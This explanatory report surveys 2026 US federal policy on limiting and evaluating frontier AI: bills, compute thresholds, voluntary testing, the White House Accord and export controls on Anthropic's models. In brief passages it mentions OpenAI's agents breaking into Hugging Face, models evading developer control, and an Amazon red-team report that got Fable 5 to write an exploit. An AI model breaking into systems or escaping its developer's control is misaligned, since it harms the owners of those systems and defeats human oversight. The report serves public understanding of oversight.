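# Binding limits on frontier AI and outside evaluation in US federal policy

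## What is a binding limit on frontier AI, and who could set one?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them, and since 2023 presidents, legislators and the companies' own executives have argued over whether the federal government should control the pace of development. A binding limit is a restriction on training, internal use or release that the government can enforce with a penalty or a court order. No federal statute set one as of 4 December 2026. On that day the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), reported that several bills and drafts were circulating but that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

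### Where a limit could attach

Developers first train a model in a data center, a building full of specialized chips. The chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts that data well. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. A government could intervene before any of this begins. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders of Vermont, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. A law could also forbid training runs above a certain size, or require developers to assess the risks before starting one.

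A developer's own staff often start using a new model well before anyone outside can. They use it to write code and run experiments, and some of that work goes into building the next model. The use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems is called recursive self-improvement. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. That definition excludes internal use, so the bill has to name it separately wherever it is meant to be covered. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026 that would also set limits before release. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*,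 it includes risk assessments before training and before internal use, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Developers choose when to test their models, and they test them during training, before internal use, before release and after release. A law could require testing at one of those points and forbid the next step until the results are in.

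Deployment can mean a chat website, paid access for other businesses, or publication of the weights for anyone to download. Strangers can copy published weights within hours, and an order to the developer does not affect those copies, so a limit on such a model has to take effect before release to work.

### Four kinds of rule

The bills in Congress mix four kinds of rule: disclosure, a test before release, an emergency stop, and a cap or ban on training.

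Disclosure requirements are the mildest binding limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, and would tell the government within 72 hours about a critical safety incident, such as theft of the weights or loss of control of the model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. The list includes help with making a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control. Reporting duties are binding, but they barely limit how fast a company develops AI, since it can meet them by publishing even an alarming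 report on time. The framework would constrain developers a little more, because they would have to comply with it, including whatever they wrote there about when to hold a model back.

A required test before release makes a company wait to release its system, as drug makers must wait to sell a new medicine in the US. The strict version requires official approval. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026 would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The less strict FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions are adequate. Developers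 would not need the IVO's consent to release a system.

An emergency stop lets a company proceed until the government finds a danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a particular model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The order would expire unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

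Only a cap or ban on training directly sets the pace of development; the other rules slow a company for as long as the test or stop lasts. The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty" for companies.

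### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A law that applies only to frontier models needs a way to pick them out, and most drafters have used training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For the usual designs, engineers estimate it as

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26 operations. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that rate, 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days.

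Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips and the planned running time, while the model's capabilities can't be known until later. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. The threshold of 10^26 operations entered federal policy with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. Public estimates at the time put every released model below that threshold. California's frontier AI law of 2025 used the same number, as did a bill in Congress that year. According to Biometric Update, the bill's drafters deliberately set the threshold high to cover frontier models and exclude routine commercial AI. The number seems to have lasted through reuse, and none of these texts bases it on a finding that danger begins at that level.

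The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold along with the original training run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by stopping the run early and doing the rest of the work under another name. But the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a fifth of the compute, the law would no longer cover that model unless Congress changed it. Sanders and Casar start with a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and The Standard reports that their proposed secretary would adjust the figure every year.

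### Tests, audits, promises and duties

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might check whether the model can break into a computer network, or whether a determined user can talk it past its refusals. An audit checks whether a company does what its own rules or the law require. A company with weak rules can pass an audit easily. The FRONTIER Act appears to address this by providing for both a yearly audit of compliance with the developer's framework and, for the largest developers, an assessment by the IVO of whether the framework is adequate. That assessment is broader than an evaluation because it covers governance and monitoring as well as the models.

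Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits. No agency can fine them for breaking that promise, but it may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed.

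A duty comes with a penalty, but the size of the penalty matters a lot. The FRONTIER Act sets most of its fines at up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. The bill's top tier covers companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. For a company at that threshold, the fine would be about a ninth of its average yearly AI spending, and a company in close competition might choose to pay it. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. A company that defies an injunction faces contempt proceedings, which are harder to treat as a business expense.

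### Who can do what

Only Congress can pass a statute that creates new duties for every developer and attaches penalties to them. In practice, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives seat counts showing that the Democratic majorities taking office in January 2027 are too small to reach 60 Senate votes or override a veto on their own. Congress can also displace state law, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its drafters had existing laws in California, New York and Illinois in mind. The roundup relays a Politico report that Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor,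 was reworking it to displace only weaker state laws. The scope of preemption matters because a weak federal statute that preempts broadly could leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

The president can act much faster, but with narrower authority. Executive orders are directives to officials within the executive branch, as Ballotpedia's *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence* explains. An order can bind a private company only by using power that a statute already gives. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its reporting rule. Orders also last only as long as a president wants them. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of a federal AI statute, dates Biden's order to 30 October 2023; the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*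 (2026) says that Trump eliminated his predecessor's AI policies immediately on returning to office. Trump's orders start from the dominance argument, the claim that the United States must lead the world in AI and should judge policy by its effect on that lead. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to "dominance across many domains." Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to new models, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The suspension of Anthropic's models that same month raised the practical question of how much further a president could go under older statutes.

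The Commerce Department already runs export controls, which require a license before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons, and it uses them often. In November 2026 alone, Lau and colleagues report, it issued a rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centers and put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign firms subject to special license requirements. These rules control who abroad gets the hardware, but they don't limit how large a model an American company may train at home. The department also houses CAISSI, a small AI testing center called CAISI until autumn 2026. The FRONTIER Act would add a new Under Secretary to write the safety rules and license the IVOs, and would let the Secretary issue emergency orders.

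Courts cannot set a limit on their own initiative. In the cases brought to them, they can order a company to comply, impose a penalty, or strike down a limit that exceeds an agency's statutory authority or violates the Constitution. Under the FRONTIER Act, challenges to an emergency order would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then to the D.C. Circuit. Private lawsuits can also discourage companies from restraining development. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions antitrust suits that accuse AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. A company would find that charge much easier to answer if it were obeying a statute.

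### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Counsel Stack |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (Trump) | Federal Register |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House |
| December 2025 | Executive order on a national AI policy framework | White House |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Associated Press |
| 25 March 2026 | Data center moratorium bill (S. 4214) | U.S. Senate |
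| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | LegiScan |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | The Standard |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord; Executive Order 14434 | Arnold & Porter |
| 4 October 2026 | Announcement of the interagency Super Intelligence Force | Crowell & Moring |
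| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | Lau and colleagues |

### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence." The new term can mislead readers because it covers the same technology. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* quotes the statutory definition that the new term takes over: a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition includes ordinary spam filters. The order changes no statute, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

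In ordinary use, and in the Sanders and Casar bill, the word has a much narrower meaning, and whether any such system exists yet is hypothetical or at least disputed. In their summary, Sanders and Casar apply it to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other accounts word the first test differently. Cappelletti uses "exceeds," and The Standard uses "surpasses." A system that only equalled people would fall under the sponsors' summary but perhaps not under the other two versions. Developers would want to know which wording a court would apply, because the penalties run up to 20 years in prison.

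## What do the voluntary federal arrangements ask of developers?

Under the voluntary arrangements it set up in 2026, the Trump administration asks developers to let the government test powerful models before release and to adopt internal controls that an outside auditor checks. The arrangements carry no penalties, and a developer can decline either request without breaking the law.

### Executive Order 14409

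The push for government testing sped up in April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

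The order's testing provisions deal with one risk, cyberattack. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the work of building the program, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. Because the threshold depends on tested ability rather than training compute, a model trained with little compute could qualify if it were good enough at hacking, but a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify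 even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can provide access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would get the model early to strengthen their own defenses. Three days of access would still meet the order's terms. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

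The order does not say what happens if the tests go badly. A high score makes a model "covered," but it gives no official the power to delay the model. The order makes more sense as a way to give defenders a head start. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If a new model can find a vulnerability in a hospital's software, a few weeks' notice may be enough for someone to fix it. Notice is much less useful against the danger that a model will escape its developer's control.

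The clearinghouse may also be short of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse funds for fiscal year 2027.

### The unpublished testing framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which outside observers had expected to read. An official told Axios that the White House does not share every unclassified document with the public.

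Officials went over the framework with selected companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that Nvidia sent staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that they could not scan or photograph the document, so they were essentially relying on memory afterwards.

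Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about those briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites them as saying that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." A source told Axios in September that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean." The classified threshold may be more exact, but the order only provides for sharing the assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company may not be able to check its model against that threshold.

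The handling rules seem more definite. During the review, which would involve officials from several parts of the administration, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could access them, and log that access in detail. These protections matter to developers because a stolen copy of the weights could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The executive order itself gives a company no right to sue if the government mishandles its model.

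Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, because later training can change what a model does. With this timing, however, the framework does little about internal use, which may already have gone on for months.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and specifies that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. This gap is odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can take back published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Part of the reason may be that many of the best open models are Chinese, and Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that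 the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. That doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending it to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

By September, companies still did not know whom in the government to approach or who would review their models. The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that unreleased models cause. That omission became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A White House official told Axios that work with industry on implementation was continuing.

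### The White House Accord, layer by layer

The order asks for access to models, while the Accord of 29 September asks companies to police themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord, which Crowell & Moring describes as a single page with four layers of controls.

The first layer is a set of internal controls. Companies would monitor their models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and would prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. These controls are considerably broader than the executive order because they cover more risks and start during training, but each company designs its own. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI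 accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027.

An internal team at each company would then check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fix any problems. The companies agreed to form these teams by 31 December. Members would know the systems well and could presumably act quickly, but they would work for the company they were checking.

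The companies also promised to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. Monitoring that looked for only a few crude kinds of hacking could therefore pass, as long as it did so reliably. Each company is to pick, hire and pay its own auditor, with hiring due by 31 December. In its account of the Accord, Crowell & Moring mentions no license or approval that an auditor would need, but notes that California has just created a validation process for AI auditors.

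It's also unclear what standards the auditors would apply. The signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards," so the companies under audit would write the standards together. The schedule also has them hire an auditor a month before the deadline for minimum internal standards, so an auditor who started work on 1 January might have no settled standards to apply until February.

An independent committee of the board of directors would oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor. The companies "will aim to" have this committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Directors can replace a chief executive, so the committee would have real power if it took an alarming report seriously. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is delayed. Crowell & Moring's summary of the Accord includes no duty to publish the auditor's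 report or send it to the government. If only the committee reads the report, outsiders would be unable to tell whether the auditor had found serious problems.

Companies still face no fines for breaching the Accord, but the dates from the December meeting make a breach easier to notice. In January, journalists and legislators can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023, and Congress had not enacted a federal equivalent three years later.

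### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which he said would coordinate the federal government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." Crowell & Moring name four leaders: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

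The Force must consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported the start of the work on 16 October, which would make the report due in mid-February.

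The Force has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." It isn't obvious what the Force could do to a company that didn't report one. Congress has not passed a law defining an AI incident or assigning responsibility for investigating one. But some members of the Force have their own powers, and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies whether or not they signed the Accord.

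### CAISSI's capacity

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as it is now called, is an obvious candidate to check any of this. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST had earlier signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not include other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the testing.

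CAISSI has very little money for this work. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend roughly that much on AI every day, about $9 million, and CAISSI has to test the models of several such companies. Developers can supply access and other agencies can supply expertise, but CAISSI would still struggle to test many models thoroughly or to keep staff whom the developers want to hire.

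CAISI also lacks a permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while still running NIST.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press gives no official explanation. CAISSI can't order a company to do anything, so its main influence comes from telling customers, legislators and other researchers what it found. The article compares it with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, shares the data and then sets national standards. CAISSI now neither shares its test data on frontier models nor sets national standards for them.

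Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, so the details are uncertain. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings about cybersecurity or biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps a bigger budget. Both views could be right. A bigger budget would let CAISSI run better tests, but outsiders would have little reason to trust the results if the White House could quietly withhold them.

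### Arguments over the voluntary approach

Supporters can point out that the administration finished a testing framework within 60 days of the order, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still a bill in December. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework as models change, without waiting for Congress. But the framework was quick partly because it left out difficult provisions that a statute would need, such as a definition of the models it covered. A court could strike down a statutory definition that relied on companies knowing what the government meant.

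Voluntary testing also gives developers access to classified expertise. The NSA knows a great deal about which attacks work on real networks, and a developer could not buy that knowledge from a private testing firm. Keeping the tests secret also prevents developers from training models to pass them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secure work for the Pentagon and take no money from the developers. This would address much of the objection without making the tests public, though testing would take somewhat longer.

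The case for cooperation is that companies will show more to a partner than to a regulator. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry," according to IAPP. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described it as an important step. The case seems right for finding and patching software flaws, since neither the government nor the developer wants a new model to cause a wave of break-ins. Their interests diverge when test results give a company reason to hold back a model it has spent billions of dollars on. The Congressional Research Service lists other weak points: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the problem.

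Some critics think the program is less voluntary than it looks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Smaller companies that missed the briefings must decide whether to opt in to rules they haven't read. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could come to feel mandatory to companies.

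There is some evidence for this view. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces." Companies had a recent reason to want that, because weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals, and Anthropic temporarily disabled access to them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both frustrated by what they saw as inconsistent safety reviews and hoped the framework would make the reviews more predictable. If companies take part mainly because they fear a sudden order, much of the program's success comes from powers outside it.

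## Can the executive branch stop a model under existing law?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for every customer. The controls required no new statute, court order or vote. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The executive branch has several other powers over AI developers, but most would be harder to use to stop a model.

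### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and gave a small group of partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

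Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for something the general rules may allow. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice," and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

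Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, to require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared this, as Miami Herald (2026) reported, but he gave few reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had no specific details and that officials had described a possible "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) only verbally.

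The order applied to foreigners, but Americans also lost access because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The domestic shutdown therefore resulted partly from how AI companies sign up customers. A developer that already checked passports could have kept its American customers, so the government can't count on the same result next time.

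The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company had a reason to play the problem down, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check this claim. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI handled such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how the risk was unacceptable a few weeks earlier, but Anthropic is the only source for this account, and the researchers may have been answering a narrower question.

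The controls ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

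Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). No statute requires anyone to approve an AI model, and the executive order Trump had signed four weeks earlier disclaims mandatory licensing. The letter also affected at least one competitor. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, but it warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default."

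### Do export controls cover a chatbot?

Export controls cover goods, software and technology, but they may not cover a conversation with a model. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, their text goes to a data center, where the model processes it and returns an answer, and the weights stay in the data center.

BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website, and that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have little reason to consider that bill if BIS already had the power. The firm also sees a problem with treating the model itself as controlled "technology," because the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or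 use some other item, and Lutnick's letter doesn't identify one.

The government has a stronger argument if its claim covers only the model's outputs. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been targeting offensive outputs rather than claiming jurisdiction over AI models generally. A working exploit is software, and sending one to a user abroad looks much more like an export than sending a recipe does. But this argument would justify controls on particular outputs more easily than a ban on all foreign use. The military-intelligence regulation also names specific countries, while the letter applied even to Canadians and Germans.

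Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Legion argues that the government exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls about a week later, which gave it grounds to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. This could easily happen again, because a suspension of a few weeks can achieve its purpose before a judge reaches the merits.

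Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual judicial review of agency action. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it generally can't challenge a decision on the ground that officials weighed the evidence badly. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would ignore a letter to test its legality.

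There was little review inside the government either. Commerce normally consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments on license applications, but Kessler testified that is-informed letters don't require their formal sign-off. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether he followed the interagency and public notice process in the act's section on emerging technologies, and if not, what authority he had to bypass it. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for an answer by 26 June.

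Export controls have two large gaps even if the courts accept Commerce's reading. They don't stop American employees from training a model in the United States or using it internally, though a letter that covers foreign employees can disrupt that work. They also generally exempt software and technology that a developer has published for anyone to use, so they do little to restrict open models.

### Emergency economic powers

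The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. He can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The emergency lasts a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers if the president vetoes the resolution.

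A president could probably use IEEPA to keep a model away from a hostile government's hackers, since the threat and the customer would both be foreign. The law fits much less well if an American company is losing control of its own model in Virginia, because the threat would be domestic and an American's use of the model may involve no foreign interest for the president to block.

The act also exempts "informational materials," which Congress added to protect the trade in books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, partly because of this exemption. An AI developer would surely argue that the exemption covers its model's answers. That argument seems strong for essays but weaker for working exploit code. The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs also bears on how broadly a president can read the act's general language.

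### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could get what it needed for the Korean War. The act lets the president allocate materials and services, demand information about the industrial base, and make companies fill defense orders before commercial ones.

President Biden based the reporting requirement in his 2023 order on the power to demand information. Besides the 10^26 threshold, the order set a much lower one, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models did in safety tests. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

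The statute survived the revocation, so another president could try the same thing. Unlike export controls, reports like these would tell officials about a model while the developer was still training it, but they wouldn't let officials stop the training. The penalties are also weak. The act caps the fine for refusing to provide information at $10,000, although it allows up to a year in prison.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to compel the company to supply Claude without its usage restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth didn't use the act, so no court has decided whether it allows the government to make a company supply a product on terms the company has refused.

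In theory, a president could also slow commercial training by putting defense orders first in line for chips and data centers. But under the act, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. Wanting to slow down AI wouldn't satisfy that test.

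### Federal procurement

The government can refuse to buy a model and can sometimes make its contractors stop using it. The Pentagon did both to Anthropic in early 2026 because the company insisted on limits that the Pentagon wanted removed.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

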